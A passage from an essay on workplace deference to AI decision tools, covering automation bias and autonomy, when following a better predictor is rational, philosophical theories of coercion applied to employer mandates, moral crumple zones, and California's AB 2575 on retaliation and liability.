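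Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot check or could check only very slowly. They think human intervention might even be undesirable in such cases. They object to strong automation bias, and offer three arguments that it interferes with autonomy. Two use a procedural conception, on which autonomy depends on how a person forms and revises the beliefs she acts on. The other uses a substantive conception, which also requires certain attitudes, such as regarding oneself as entitled to decide.

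The argument from inconsistency starts from the premise that an autonomous person does not act on beliefs that she could easily see are incompatible. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine an experienced radiologist examining a lung nodule that an AI system classifies as benign. She sees spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily. Confident that both are warning signs, she concludes that the nodule needs follow-up, but she discharges the patient because she believes the system has more authority. Her action conflicts with her conclusion, so she is not acting autonomously.

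The argument works only if the clinician still believes that the nodule needs follow-up when she discharges the patient. If the system's answer has changed her mind, she is acting on her new belief and there is no conflict. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the argument does not cover people who are unsure of themselves and trust the system more. Even if she still believes the nodule needs follow-up, she may be acting irrationally without losing her autonomy, because people often do things they think unwise and those decisions are still theirs.

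The argument from belief revision applies to some of the unsure cases. An autonomous person must be able to revise her beliefs in response to evidence. Her trust in a system rests partly on how often she has seen it get things right, so repeated errors should reduce that trust. If she keeps abandoning correct judgements for wrong outputs without her trust changing, there is reason to doubt that she is exercising this ability.

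One mistake proves little, as Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge. But suppose a loan officer believes a score is wrong 5 per cent of the time and then sees it fail on 12 of 20 gig workers. If she were right about the error rate and the errors were independent, the chance of at least 12 failures would be less than one in a billion. Trusting the score as much as before for gig workers would be very hard to defend.

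Jovchevski and colleagues do not say how many errors are enough. Staff also often never learn about the errors. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, the loan officer does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. An officer whose trust stays the same may therefore be able to revise it but have no evidence of errors.

The substantive argument concerns how employees come to see themselves. Its first premise is that an autonomous decision-maker regards herself as a legitimate authority on the decision. The second is that organisations can weaken this attitude by treating AI outputs as objective, demanding long justifications for disagreement and giving staff less practice in judging for themselves. To support this premise, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment with 84 students, who thought identical reasoning was more objective and rational when it came from an expert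 system than from a human adviser. The third premise is that following an output despite contrary evidence may be a sign that the person no longer sees herself as entitled to decide. If so, her action is not fully autonomous, even if her beliefs are consistent.

This argument is a good explanation of why a caseworker who once challenged bad outputs might come to assume that it is not her place. It fits badly with a surgeon who doubts a protocol but follows it because she respects the evidence behind it. She may be confident in her authority and exercising it by choosing to defer. A trainee who thinks she should not yet decide alone may also be right.

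Autonomy matters to employees, but losing it is seldom the main harm of a bad decision. If a loan officer wrongly refuses a small business, the owner's lost loan matters more than the officer's autonomy. Giving the officer more autonomy would do little to justify decisions that are worse for applicants.

### Is following the better predictor simply rational?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether a user's trust in a system is calibrated depends on the system's actual performance, whatever she thinks of her own ability. They are replying to the objection that she might seem rational rather than biased when she follows a system more accurate than she is despite her doubts. Low confidence may explain why she trusts the system too much, but it does not make that trust appropriate.

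The reply omits that someone choosing between her own judgement and a system's has to compare how accurate each is. If the system is right 70 per cent of the time, a person who is right 60 per cent of the time should normally follow it, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time should not. Her confidence may be the best evidence she has of her own accuracy, though the two can differ.

The loan-officer case described earlier is a better reply. The officer thinks the applicant is creditworthy but rates his confidence at only two out of four. He follows the system's high-risk label because the system has a good general record, even though he knows its data include too few gig workers.

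The strength of this reply depends on how badly the system does on such applicants. Suppose the officer, working alone, would judge 65 per cent of them correctly. The table gives the chance that he is right when he and the system disagree, assuming that their errors are independent and that the system is equally accurate for good and bad risks.

| Accuracy assumed for the system | Chance that the officer is right |
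|---|---|
| 90%, its overall record | 17% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 50% | 65% |

An officer who relies on the system's overall record will think he is probably wrong when he disagrees with it. If the system is right about only half of gig workers, he should keep his own judgement. But if it is right about 70 per cent of them, he should still defer when both kinds of error are equally bad, even though gig workers are underrepresented in the data. Their underrepresentation is a reason to trust the output less, but he cannot tell from it how much less.

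The officer therefore made a mistake in his reasoning, even if deferring turns out to be the better policy. He relied on a general record when he knew of a specific reason to doubt that it applied. His low confidence was also a reason to look further, for instance by asking for another year of bank statements. He considered only two unsatisfactory answers when he may have been able to get a better one.

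Jovchevski and colleagues say we could call the officer's decision biased if it proves incorrect. But Fok's objection to judging reliance by its outcome applies here too, and it would be better to judge the officer's reasoning at the time.

Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose past choices they could see. Among players who had judged the partner very likely not to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Some players may have thought the AI had found a pattern they had missed. But the label alone seems to have changed how much weight they gave the advice, so people who defer to an AI system may not have compared its accuracy with their own.

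### Four cases compared

We can compare the criteria on four hypothetical cases. An office worker uses a spelling checker for a letter. A nurse uses a dosing tool that her hospital has tested on its own adult patients. A loan officer sees a gig worker's score from a tool known to be inaccurate for gig workers. A care coordinator sees a discharge date that a company predicted from how long similar patients stayed, and the company has published no test of its predictions.

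| Criterion | Spelling checker | Validated dosing tool | Loan score | Discharge date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | High trust suits common words, but not names | High trust suits patients like those in the test | High trust is unwarranted | Staff cannot tell how much trust is warranted |
| Authority over belief | Yes, for ordinary spelling | Yes, within the tested range | No, unless the officer is less accurate still | Not on how long the patient needs care |
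| Responsiveness | Matters little | Matters for implausible doses and unusual patients | Requires acting on the known gap | Requires acting on the patient's actual condition |
| Duty to judge | None | Light for the calculation, heavier for the choice of treatment | Substantial if refusal would do serious harm | Heavy |
| Autonomy | Barely affected | Barely affected if staff understand why they defer | At risk if the officer stops trusting himself | At risk if staff no longer feel entitled to disagree |

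Responsiveness and the duty to judge matter more when the possible harm is greater. A writer who accepts every correction without looking is not being responsive, but that hardly matters if the worst result is a misspelt surname.

The dosing tool creates a sharper conflict. Calibration and authority support following it without reconsidering each calculation, but a strong duty to judge would require the nurse to think through every dose. Accuracy should probably come first here, because patients gain little from reflection that does not improve the dose. The nurse should still check that the patient resembles those the tool was tested on and that the dose is not absurd.

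If the loan officer is even less accurate than the score, calibration favours following the score, but the duty to judge still requires him to address the applicant's evidence. Following the score might minimise errors, but if a refusal would do serious harm, the applicant can reasonably expect more than the better of two poor guesses. The bank could ask for more information or send the application to someone who understands irregular incomes.

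Even if a better test showed that the company's predictions were usually within a day of the actual length of stay, staff could trust the discharge date only as a forecast of when a patient will leave, not as a judgment that she can leave safely. If a coordinator sees that the patient cannot yet dress herself but signs the discharge because she trusts the date, her reliance is objectionable. If she signs because her manager will discipline her for missing a target, she may have judged both the date and the patient correctly, and the objection is mainly to her employer's pressure on her.

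## When does pressure to defer become coercion?

Suppose a care coordinator signs a discharge she thinks is unsafe because her manager will dismiss her if she doesn't. On one influential account, her employer coerces her if carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Both conditions are hard to apply to a job, because employers are normally entitled to direct their staff, and staff are normally free to leave.

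Whether pressure counts as coercion matters because many people think that coercion reduces the responsibility of the person who gives in, and that anyone who uses it needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that few people think it is always unjustified, since societies rely on it to enforce the law. Philosophers usually don't count mere disapproval, wheedling or emotional manipulation as coercion, so an employer can pressure staff in ways that are wrong but not coercive.

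### Threats, offers and warnings

Most recent discussion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On a simplified version of his account, an employer coerces a reviewer into not overriding an AI system if and only if:

1. The employer aims to keep her from overriding it.
2. The employer communicates a claim to her.
3. According to that claim, if she overrides, the employer will bring about a consequence that makes overriding less desirable to her than not overriding.
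4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not override.
6. Part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely.

Nozick also requires that the consequence would leave the person being pressured worse off. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, gives his example of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if someone says another word. The other person may stop talking because there is no point in going on, but the man has not coerced him. A manager who tells staff that nobody will read their objections might silence them in much the same way.

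Nozick distinguishes threats from warnings with the example of an employer that says it will close if its workers vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if it would prefer to stay open and commits itself to closing in order to influence the vote, but giving a warning if it would close after such a vote anyway and only wants the workers to know. The handout describes a disputed case in which the employer really would close but announces this to deter the workers. A claims manager who tells staff that a client will cancel its contract if costs rise may be warning them. If she chose the penalty herself to discourage overrides, she is threatening them, even if she puts it politely.

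Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because both can take the form "I will do this only if you do that". A robber says he will harm a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and a salesman says he will withhold a holiday unless a customer pays. Refusing the robber leaves the passer-by worse off than she would normally be, whereas the customer can refuse the salesman without ending up worse off. Philosophers call the situation used for this comparison the baseline. "You can keep your job if you follow the system" could be a threat or an offer, depending on whether the baseline includes having the job.

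### Which baseline?

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He showed the difference with a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since the slave would have expected a beating anyway. But most people would say the owner is threatening him, because nobody should be beating him.

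An employer that has always dismissed staff for overriding an AI system raises the same problem. A coordinator who joined last month could expect to lose her job if she overrode it, so the threat of dismissal leaves her no worse off than she would be in the usual course of events. If that meant the threat was not coercive, an employer could avoid coercion by making its threats routine. A moralised baseline avoids this result because it is based on what the employer may rightly do to her.

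When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers. Michael Gorr argued that her preferences should decide in every case. But workers might prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and on Gorr's view firing them for shirking would then count as coercion. A caseworker's wish to ignore every AI output and keep her job doesn't show that she is entitled to do so.

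Someone can also make people worse off without threatening them. *Coercion* (2026), a companion handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, mentions a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. An employer that offers new recruits less discretion than their predecessors had could argue that it, too, is only making a poorer offer.

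Alan Wertheimer, the most prominent defender of a moralised baseline, proposed two tests in his 1987 book *Coercion*. To be coercive, a proposal must threaten to make the person worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and it must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed for several baselines and thought that the right one depends on what is at issue. Whether an employee counts as coerced could therefore depend on whether we are asking if she deserves blame or if a contract binds her.

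Under Wertheimer's tests, critics can't show that a mandate to defer is wrong by calling it coercive, because they must first show that the employer has no right to penalise employees for overriding the AI. His approach also makes it hard to explain how coercion could ever be justified, as it seems to be when the police arrest a violent man.

On a non-moralised account, which defines coercion without reference to whether it is wrong, two people can agree that a mandate is coercive and still disagree about whether the employer should impose it. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) bases the moral objection to coercion on the idea that it undermines freedom. On that view, a hospital that threatens to dismiss nurses for ignoring a sepsis alert might reduce their freedom for a good reason.

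### Coercion as the use of power

Nozick and most of his successors explain coercion by how a threat changes the victim's situation, an approach that *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls "coercee-focused". In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Scott Anderson (2010) argues that these philosophers neglect what makes serious threats possible. In his view, a powerful agent coerces someone when it uses, or threatens to use, its ability to stop them from acting. His clearest examples are killing, injuring, shackling and imprisoning people. He also includes denying them food, shelter or tools, and considers including exclusion from the banking system.

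Losing a job restricts some employees' options more than others'. A programmer with three other offers might lose a week's pay, while a nurse whose employer can have her licence revoked could lose the only work she is trained for. Scott Anderson does not discuss AI mandates, but his approach suggests that the nurse's employer is much closer to coercion than the programmer's, even if both employees find the threat equally unpleasant.

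He also holds that an official who stays within her institutional role does not herself coerce anyone, though the organisation may coerce through her. By this reasoning, a supervisor who applies head office's agreement target is not the coercer, but her company may be. If she threatened someone with a bad appraisal to settle a private quarrel, she would be using that power on her own behalf.

The two approaches also differ over targets that apply to totals, such as naviHealth's limit on days of care. Nozick wondered whether coercing a person into doing something also means coercing them into the particular way they choose to do it. A coordinator with a limit on total days might keep a frail man five days longer and send a woman home early to compensate. The employer pressed the coordinator to reduce the total but did not choose which patient to send home early, so on Nozick's account it is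 unclear whether the employer coerced the coordinator into that discharge. Scott Anderson does not have to match each threat to a particular act, because he identifies coercion with what the coercer does.

### Economic compulsion

Some writers think that the need to earn a living is itself coercive. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that property law forces people without property to accept an employer's terms, because it stops them from taking the food they need. He thought workers also coerced employers by threatening to withhold their labour, and he did not assume that all coercion of this kind was wrong. Hale's view is a good answer to anyone who thinks markets are free of coercion. But it does little to show which AI mandates are objectionable, because on his view an employer that requires staff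 to arrive at nine is also coercing them.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, asked in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) whether workers are free to stop working for others if only a few can do so. He imagined ten people in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to take the key as long as the others don't, but they are not free to leave as a group. Similarly, 200 nurses might work under a strict target for agreeing with the AI, while nearby hospitals without such a target have five vacancies. The employer could point to a nurse who left for a better job, but that would not show that the other 199 could do the same.

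Zimmerman thought an employer's offer could be coercive if the employer had prevented the worker from getting something better. In his example, an employer offers a very low wage to someone stranded on an island after stopping anyone from building a boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in keeping the worker on the island, and that the low wage is better described as exploitation. An employer that threatened to blacklist departing nurses would similarly be restricting their alternatives, while one that merely operated in a town with few hospitals would not.

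Joan McGregor thinks a party can coerce another by using its superior bargaining power, even if it did not create the other's weakness. The weaker party must depend on the stronger, for instance because she has nobody else to deal with, and the stronger must be able to influence whether she suffers serious harm. On this account, a town's only hospital would be coercing a nurse if it took advantage of the fact that she would lose her health insurance along with her job.

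### The argument that mandates coerce

A critic of a mandate to follow an AI system could combine these ideas into an argument:

1. The employer threatens to penalise the worker if she overrides the system.
2. Her baseline includes keeping her job while exercising the judgement that her role requires.
3. The penalty would leave her below that baseline.
4. She has no acceptable alternative to complying.
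5. She complies because of the threat.
6. Therefore, the employer coerces her.

The employer doesn't have to state the threat openly. Scott Anderson points out that people often judge whether a threat is credible by what similar agents have done in the past. If staff have seen colleagues lose their jobs after missing an agreement target, a manager may be able to threaten them just by mentioning the target in an appraisal. The manager could even be bluffing. Serena Olsaretti argues that a bluff can leave a person free to act otherwise but still make her compliance involuntary, because she sees no acceptable alternative.

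An employer that disputes the baseline could argue that the worker agreed to take direction. Craig Carr gives the example of a coach who threatens to bench a player unless he sticks to the game plan. Such threats are part of the accepted relationship between coaches and players, so they don't reduce the player's freedom in any interesting sense. A claims reviewer has similarly accepted that her employer can set her hours, choose her software and tell her how to classify claims.

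But the player has not agreed to everything the coach might demand. If the coach threatened to drop him unless he injured an opponent, the conventions of sport would not justify the threat. A hospital that hires a nurse to assess patients, and tells them that she does, has made her judgement part of the job. If it redefined the job as entering the system's decisions, a new recruit would have less reason to object, but patients would have a stronger complaint if nobody told them about the change.

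Threatening to dismiss someone can be wrong even when the employer has a legal right to dismiss staff at will, that is, for almost any reason. Similarly, a blackmailer may have a right to reveal an affair but no right to demand money for keeping quiet. Stephen White argues that such threats are wrong because they unfairly make the victim responsible for whether the threatener carries them out. A manager who says "approve this stay and you're fired" makes a patient's care depend on a nurse's willingness to lose her income.

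Mitchell Berman holds that a threat is wrongful only if carrying it out would be wrongful. On his view, the employer would have to show that dismissing a nurse for refusing to endanger a patient is morally as well as legally permissible. It is hard to believe that such a dismissal is morally permissible, even in a country where she could not sue.

Most workplace rules are unobjectionable, even those that employees can be dismissed for breaking. An accountant who refuses to use the firm's spreadsheet, for example, can hardly claim to be coerced. A mandate is more troubling when following it would require staff to wrong someone else.

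### Duties that an employer cannot waive

The best defence of the worker's baseline is that an employer may not make a job conditional on breaching a duty owed to a patient or client. A hospital has no right to deprive a patient of care he is entitled to, and a nurse's contract cannot give it that right, even if the nurse consents, because the claim to care belongs to the patient.

This argument does not protect every professional opinion. A nurse owes patients good care, and when a hospital has shown that a dosing tool does better than its nurses on similar patients, following the tool may be the best way to provide that care. Requiring her to follow it would not normally make her breach her duty, even if she would have chosen a different dose. The case for calling the mandate coercive therefore depends partly on whether it is justified for other reasons.

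Whether pressure to defer is coercive also depends on how sure the worker is that the output is wrong. If she thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that it is wrong, and wrongly following it would do about as much harm as wrongly overriding it, a reasonable colleague might follow it. If she has just seen that a patient cannot stand without help, and the output recommends sending him home to an empty flat, she would knowingly put him at risk by signing the discharge.

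Workers without a professional code still have ordinary moral duties. A claims reviewer should not refuse a payment that she knows the policy covers, and a recruiter should not reject people because of their race, whatever the software recommends. Their employers cannot waive these duties any more than a hospital can waive a nurse's. But these workers often lack a professional body to define their duties and support them when they refuse to breach one.

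The argument does not cover a shop's buyer who must order whatever stock the software suggests. If she is right that nobody will want the 400 umbrellas it suggests, the shop wastes its own money, which it is entitled to risk. She might reasonably find the rule humiliating, but dismissing her for ordering fewer would not force her to choose between her job and a duty to someone else.

### Can she refuse or resign?

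If an employer threatens to dismiss a nurse for not deferring to an AI system, resigning is a real alternative only if she can find comparable work, since she would lose the job either way. John Stuart Mill thought that excluding people who depend on the goodwill of others from earning a living might be as effective as imprisoning them. His point may apply to a nurse whose visa depends on her current employer, but not to one with offers from three hospitals.

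Olsaretti calls a choice voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. By that standard, the same threat could force the nurse on a visa to comply but not the one with three job offers. The threat might still wrong both. An internal appeal, a transfer or a union's help could also give the nurse on a visa an acceptable alternative, if she could use it before the patient is discharged without risking her job.

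Whether an alternative is acceptable also depends on what the employer demands. Under Wertheimer's test, enduring a threatened beating might be an unacceptable alternative to signing a contract, but an acceptable one to committing murder. Similarly, the more harm a mandated discharge is likely to do, the more reason a coordinator has to accept dismissal rather than sign it. Awkwardly, this means she may have a weaker claim that her employer coerced her into a deadly decision than into a mildly harmful one.

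Wertheimer's test combines whether a threat is coercive with whether the person who gives in has an excuse. It seems better to judge these separately. A terrible demand does not make the employer's threat any less coercive, but it may weaken the coordinator's excuse for giving in, since a patient's life matters more than her salary.

Frankfurt set a much higher standard for coercion, under which the threat must arouse a desire so strong that it moves the person whether or not she thinks it reasonable to comply. Few employees who meet a target for agreeing with the AI feel such a desire. Most of them probably weigh the risk of losing their job against the harm to the client and decide calmly. Few other philosophers require such an overpowering desire, and under Frankfurt's standard hardly any workplace threat would be coercive.

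### Does she comply because of the threat?

An employee who believes the output is right would have followed it anyway, so a threat in her contract does not coerce her. But many people have mixed motives, and Nozick requires only that avoiding the penalty be part of their reason for following the output. A caseworker who partly trusts a score and partly fears her manager could therefore count as coerced, although she might have made the same decision without the threat.

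On Nozick's account, someone who overrides the system and loses her job was not coerced, because the threat did not change what she did. Some philosophers would call the employer's conduct *coercive* but reserve *coercion* for threats that succeed. This distinction helps describe a workplace where one coordinator gives in and another refuses. The employer treats both the same way, and the one who refuses may suffer more.

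The argument therefore succeeds only for employees who face a credible and serious penalty for overriding the output when they have a duty to someone else to do so, cannot find comparable work, and follow the output at least partly to avoid the penalty. Employers can wrong many other people by pressing them to defer, but it is harder to show that this pressure is coercive.

### From advice to dismissal

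The theories agree most about mild pressure. The table applies the theories to six cases, using what usually happens as the baseline for Nozick's conditions. The order in the last row comes with a threat of dismissal.

| Case | Nozick's conditions | Wertheimer's tests | Anderson's enforcement approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Not coercive | Not coercive | Not coercive |
| Written reason for each override | Not coercive unless meant to deter overrides | Not coercive | Not coercive |
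| Bonus for agreement | Usually an offer | Not coercive unless it replaces pay she is owed | Not coercive |
| Public ranking | Coercive if staff comply to avoid it | Rarely coercive | Rarely coercive |
| Dismissal for missing a 1% target | Coercive unless such dismissals are already normal | Coercive if the target requires a breach of duty and she cannot find similar work | Depends on the employer's power over her life |
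| Order to record the output as her own judgement | Coercive unless such orders are already normal | Coercive if she cannot find similar work | Depends on the employer's power over her life |

If an employer requires written reasons only to keep a record, it is not trying to prevent overrides, so Nozick's conditions do not apply. If it designed a tedious form to discourage overrides, the conditions might apply even to a four-minute delay. Calling that coercion seems too strict, and Wertheimer can avoid doing so because spending four minutes on a form is an acceptable alternative.

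Bonuses are more complicated because an employer can present a pay cut as a reward. In *Coercive Offers*, Stevens (1988) discusses Hillel Steiner's test, which compares how desirable the recipient finds three situations: accepting the proposal (*a*), refusing it (*b*) and never having received it (*n*). A proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*, and a mixture of the two, called a "throffer", if *a* > *n* > *b*.

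Suppose a recruiter earns £3,000 a month, and signing recommendations she thinks are wrong is as bad for her as losing £50. Her employer introduces a £200 bonus for agreeing with the AI system, with or without a cut in basic pay.

| Change to basic pay | Accepting (*a*) | Refusing (*b*) | No proposal (*n*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £3,150 | £3,000 | £3,000 | Offer |
| Cut by £100 | £3,050 | £2,900 | £3,000 | Throffer |
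| Cut by £200 | £2,950 | £2,800 | £3,000 | Threat |

The bonus is the same size in each row, so a recruiter could not tell an offer from a threat from the bonus rules alone. Stevens argues that Steiner's test is wrong because an offer can be so unattractive that accepting it is worse than refusing. The test also depends on when the comparison starts. After five years with the £200 bonus, the recruiter may consider it part of her normal pay and see its loss as a penalty.

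A pure offer can be wrong without being coercive. If an insurer paid nurses £200 for every week in which they approved no more care than the software predicted, the nurses would have a reason to harm patients, and the patients could object to the payment. The insurer would not be coercing the nurses, though, because they could refuse the money without losing anything they were owed.

Public ranking works mainly through embarrassment. Mill treated public opinion as a means of coercion, but most recent philosophers use "coercion" more narrowly. Scott Anderson considers counting "social disgrace" as a power that can disable people, but only if it stops them from doing a significant range of things. A low place on an office leaderboard would not normally do that. But if everyone knows that the bottom three lose their jobs, the ranking amounts to a threat of dismissal.

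A threat of dismissal for missing a 1 per cent target can discourage an employee from overriding the system and also press her to cut care below what it predicted, even if the employer believes it is asking only for agreement. In the earlier illustration, a coordinator with 200 typical patients would miss the target by chance in about 38 years out of 100. To reduce that risk to 5 in 100, she would have to bring the average stay about three-quarters of a day below the prediction, cutting roughly 150 days of care a year in total.

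An order to record the system's output as one's own judgement would be objectionable even if the employer set no numerical target. If a benefits officer disagrees with a refusal but must write "I have assessed this claim and find it invalid", her employer is making her deceive the claimant. The duty not to deceive does not depend on belonging to a profession, so the order wrongs a claims clerk as well as a nurse. This objection would be much weaker if the officer could write that the agency had adopted the system's recommendation and that she disagreed, because the claimant would then know what had happened and she would not have to lie.

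### Exploitation, manipulation and domination

A stronger party exploits a weaker one when it uses its bargaining position to keep most of the gains from their cooperation. Suppose an agency in a town with few jobs pays reviewers the minimum wage to sign 400 AI recommendations a day and take the blame when one is wrong. The reviewers may still prefer the job to unemployment, so the agency doesn't have to threaten them. It still exploits them if it uses their weak position to pay them so little for signing and taking the blame.

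Manipulation can change a decision without any penalty. If a manager tells nurses that a tool is right 99 per cent of the time when she knows the figure is 80 per cent, they may follow its advice willingly. She has interfered with their judgement by misinforming them, but has not threatened them.

On Philip Pettit's account, one person dominates another if she can impose her will at any time, even if she never does. The weaker person must always consider how to keep the other's favour when she makes a choice. If a hospital manager can see every alert a nurse overrides and can dismiss anyone without giving a reason, a cautious nurse may follow the system's outputs even if nobody has told her to and the hospital has never disciplined a nurse for an override.

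Another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson, argues in *Private Government* (2017) that many employers hold this kind of unaccountable power over their staff. She rejects the reply that workers can leave, because a dictatorship is still a dictatorship if its citizens can emigrate. Her argument applies to the nurse with three job offers, who may have an acceptable alternative to obeying any particular order but still has no say in how the hospital uses its power.

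Some workers may not mind deferring to an algorithm. In *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, Place (2025) objects when critics of workplace AI impose one idea of autonomy on people who reasonably prefer something else. He cites research on food-delivery riders, some of whom valued the independence of their work even though an algorithm allocated their orders. In Place's view, a researcher who calls that feeling an "illusion" relies on a contested idea of autonomy. Regulators who banned such work on those grounds could deny the riders a trade-off they wanted to make.

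A data-entry clerk may likewise willingly accept close direction in return for higher pay or shorter hours. But a claims reviewer cannot make that trade on behalf of the people whose claims she decides. If a claimant loses money because she was afraid to correct an error, her satisfaction with the job does not justify the loss.

An employer can also coerce staff when the resulting decisions are correct. Suppose the benefits agency threatens to dismiss an officer unless she records a refusal as her own judgement, and she signs because she cannot find other work. Even if an independent review later finds that the refusal was correct, the agency has forced her to lie about whose judgement it was.

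## Who answers for the error, and what does the law protect?

In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Liz Ortega, a member of the California State Assembly, says that when an AI system is wrong, nurses face a "double bind" in which they can either follow it and take the blame or override it and risk retaliation. Nurses had told her that their managers expected them to follow the system's output.

The risk a nurse takes by following an AI output and the risk she takes by overriding it usually come from different people. A patient's family, a court or a licensing board may blame her for following a wrong output, but only if it causes harm and somebody notices. Her manager can penalise her for an override the same week, even if she was right. A law that removes one risk may therefore leave the other in place.

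### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the operator of an automated system for failures she had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because the operator's mistake is easier to see than a design decision somebody else made years before.

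One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, although the light showed only that the system had sent it a signal to close. The operators made a serious mistake when they reduced the emergency cooling, but they were relying on a misleading control panel.

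In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

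Vasquez's case differs from that of a nurse who follows a tool her hospital requires, because Uber did not tell Vasquez to look at her phone. She had some control and failed to use it. Elish's idea helps explain why the law treated Vasquez and Uber so differently, but it doesn't show that Vasquez was blameless.

The idea applies more directly to the claims reviewer who gets 96 files a day and has time to check only 16. If her employer tells regulators that a person reviews every decision, and then disciplines her for missing an error in one of the other 80, it is holding her responsible for work it gave her no time to do. If the error was in one of the 16 she did check, she may deserve some of the blame.

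### Does pressure excuse the employee?

An employee who had time to see that an output was wrong may still say she followed it under threat. The threat excuses her if it would be unreasonable to blame her at all. If she deserves some blame, but less than someone who did the same thing freely, the threat only mitigates her responsibility.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed threats of this kind in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He imagined a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Somebody then threatens him with a severe penalty unless he does it. Frankfurt thinks a threat can excuse someone only if it explains what he did, so Jones is responsible if he acts because of his original decision, even if the threat would have been enough to make him do it anyway.

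Suppose two care coordinators work under the same threat of dismissal, and both sign the discharge of a man who cannot stand without help. The first has barely looked at his file and assumes the predicted discharge date is right. The second knows he is not ready and signs only to keep her job. The first cannot use the threat as an excuse, because it played no part in her decision. The threat may help the second coordinator's case, even though she knew more about the danger.

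How much it helps her is disputed. A coordinator who calmly weighs her salary against the patient's safety does not meet Frankfurt's strict standard for coercion, but she still seems less responsible than someone who sent him home for a bonus. Mitigation allows for this difference. She deserves less blame if the penalty was severe, she had no comparable job to go to and the likely harm was small. She also deserves less if she did what she safely could, such as recording her objection or telling the patient how to appeal.

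Courts are usually less willing to accept a job threat as an excuse. In American and English criminal law, the defence of duress generally requires a threat of physical violence, so fear of dismissal does not qualify. In a malpractice case, the main question is whether the professional gave the care a competent colleague would have given. A nurse normally cannot defend herself by saying that her manager told her to follow the software, though the instruction may make the hospital liable as well.

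Shares of liability for damages must total 100 per cent, so if a jury puts 30 per cent of the fault on a nurse, only 70 per cent remains for everybody else. Moral responsibility has no fixed total to divide. An employer that threatens to dismiss a nurse unless she follows a dangerous output can be fully to blame for the threat, however much blame she deserves for giving in.

### What AB 2575 would have changed

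Ortega's bill, AB 2575, was meant to address both sides of the double bind. She introduced it in February 2026 with backing from the California Nurses Association and the state's federation of labour unions. It covered clinical decision support systems, meaning software whose predictions or recommendations inform patient care.

The 18 June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against staff who give direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding an AI output or relying on one. Staff would still have had to meet the applicable standard of care and stay within their scope of practice, the work their licence allows. A worker who faced retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. A later version, as CalMatters summarises it, would have required the commissioner to enforce the rule.

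AB 2575 would also have barred one defence to lawsuits, both for developers and for hospitals that selected or deployed an AI system. Suppose a dosing tool recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse gives it and the patient sues the tool's developer. Without the bill, the developer could argue that the nurse's failure to override the tool was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the developer's fault and the injury. If the court agreed, the developer would owe nothing.

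California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but without AB 2575 they can still try to put the whole blame on the nurse. The bill would still have let them present evidence of her share of the fault. A jury might have found her 30 per cent responsible, but her mistake could not have cleared everybody else.

Protecting staff who rely on a tool can undo, in part, the effect of protecting those who override it. In the earlier model, with 8 units of blame for a wrong override and 2 for wrongly following the output, removing the penalty for disagreeing lowers the override threshold from 100 to 80 per cent. If a law also halved the blame for wrongly following the output, the threshold would rise to 8/9, or about 89 per cent. It is fair to shield staff who reasonably trusted a tool their employer chose, but doing so also makes following the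 tool a little safer for them.

### The hospitals' objections

Hospitals, doctors' associations, health insurers and technology companies opposed AB 2575. Their main complaint was that the bill would stop employers from dealing with bad overrides. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) gives the example of a clinician who wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert and whose patient is then harmed. The association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from the opponents to state senators, claims that a hospital could face liability for responding to such an error with peer review, discipline or any other remedy.

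Hospitals would also have had to describe each system's training data, validation and limits to staff who asked. The opponents said that many of these categories did not apply to older software, and that the cost of compliance would fall hardest on hospitals serving poor communities. According to Capitol Weekly, the Department of Public Health estimated its own costs at $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, and the Labor Commissioner's office estimated $3 million to $7 million.

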